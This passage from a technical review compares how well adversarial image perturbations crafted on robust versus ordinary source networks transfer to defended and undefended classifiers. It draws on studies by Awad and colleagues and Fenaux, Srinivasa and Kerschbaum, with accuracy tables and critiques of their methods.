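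*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) applies a mild version of this idea to targeted attacks. The attacker makes targeted examples using a source model that has had a small amount of adversarial training, enough to make it slightly robust. This training is meant to make the attack rely on robust features, which small changes to a picture cannot easily alter.

Experiments by Engstrom and colleagues suggest why targeted attacks made on a robust network could transfer. When they altered a picture to match another picture's features on a robust network, it came to look like the other picture. A targeted attack on a robust source should therefore have to add visible traces of the target class, which other networks are more likely to recognise than a pattern that only one network responds to. Robustness probably helps only up to a point, because if the source is too robust, the attack may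 not reach the target within its perturbation budget, even on the source itself.

The two larger studies of robust sources are both untargeted. Awad and colleagues adversarially trained 36 network architectures with the same method and a budget of 2/255. For the transfer test they chose four small networks as sources and eight larger ones as victims, each in an ordinary and a robust version. The attack was momentum integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over 20 copies of the picture, from almost black to full brightness. At a budget of 16/255, the victims had these average accuracies on 2,000 attacked ImageNet pictures, so lower numbers mean better transfer:

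| Source | Ordinary victims | Robust victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Robust | 26.58% | 13.16% |

On clean images, robust networks from the victims' families had accuracies of roughly 59% to 69%. The attacks from ordinary sources therefore lowered accuracy by 11 to 21 percentage points, and those from robust sources by 46 to 56. The effect also held across architectures, with accuracy falling to 9.02% when source and victim were both convolutional and to 11.95% when both were transformers.

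Awad and colleagues think that robust networks depend on the same meaningful parts of a picture. In their example, a robust DenseNet-121 responded mainly to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version responded to feather texture and patches of background. If so, an attack that damages the shared features would work on other robust networks too. The explanation fits Engstrom and colleagues' results, but a few example pictures cannot establish it.

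The set-up also favours a large effect. All the robust networks came from the same team and had the same kind of training, which may have given them shared weaknesses. The attack's budget was eight times the one used in training, well beyond the range the robust victims were trained to resist.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested a wider range of defences at smaller budgets. They ran nine untargeted attacks on 181 networks and took the defended ones from RobustBench, where different teams had trained them in different ways. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the rise in the error rate over clean pictures, in percentage points, averaged over the nine attacks:

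| Source | CIFAR-10, undefended victims | CIFAR-10, defended victims | ImageNet, undefended victims | ImageNet, defended victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.43 | 2.54 | 33.21 | 1.70 |
| Least robust defended | 14.72 | 7.15 | 5.36 | 3.41 |
| Median defended | 20.85 | 9.00 | 8.16 | 4.22 |
| Most robust defended | 22.23 | 8.27 | 7.75 | 4.38 |

Attacks worked best when the source and victim models were of the same kind. Subtracting the clean error rate also changes these results a lot. The defended ImageNet networks misclassified 30.04% of images attacked from undefended sources, but they misclassified 28.34% before the attack, a difference of 1.70 percentage points.

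Attacks made on a defended source model had more than twice the effect on defended victims, but the effect was still small. On ImageNet, the best attack from a defended source produced a rise of 8.15 points, compared with 3.67 for the best from an undefended source. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 17.19 and 4.61. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks badly underestimated transfer to defended networks because they used only undefended sources. The targeted results of Wang and colleagues may underestimate it for the same reason.

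Awad and colleagues found that robust sources were also better against ordinary victims, but Fenaux and colleagues found them much worse. The sources' degree of robustness could explain the difference. Training at 2/255 produces a slightly robust network, while most RobustBench entries are designed to resist 4/255 on ImageNet or 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The larger attack budget used by Awad and colleagues may also have helped, since altering robust features takes a bigger change.

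Results for LGV, one of the nine attacks, weakly support this explanation. LGV continues to train its source model at a high learning rate before the attack, which Fenaux and colleagues believe removes some of the model's robustness. With the most robust source, LGV reached an error rate of 95.48% on undefended CIFAR-10 victims, while no other attack exceeded 33%. The extra training may have made the source behave like a less robust model, although it could also have helped in some other way.

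It is less clear whether a more robust source helps against defended victims. Fenaux and colleagues chose ten defended CIFAR-10 networks, one from each tenth of the robustness ranking, and used each to attack all the others. For all nine attack methods, the correlation between the source's robust accuracy and the success of its examples lay between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that the two are unrelated. But with only ten sources, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the experiment rules out a very strong relationship but not a moderate one.

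An attacker may also not know whether the victim is defended. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this as a game in which the defender either announces its choice of model or keeps it secret. Secrecy helped the defender in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than 1.04 percentage points of accuracy. The attacker usually did best with a defended source model, because the defender did best by using a defended model most of the time.

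Neither of these two studies recorded how often the victim gave the label the attacker had chosen, which is the important measurement for targeted attacks. In the tests by Awad and colleagues, robust victims misclassified almost 87% of pictures when the source was also robust. The targeted success rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 87%, and L2T's results on NRP show that error rates and targeted success rates can differ greatly.
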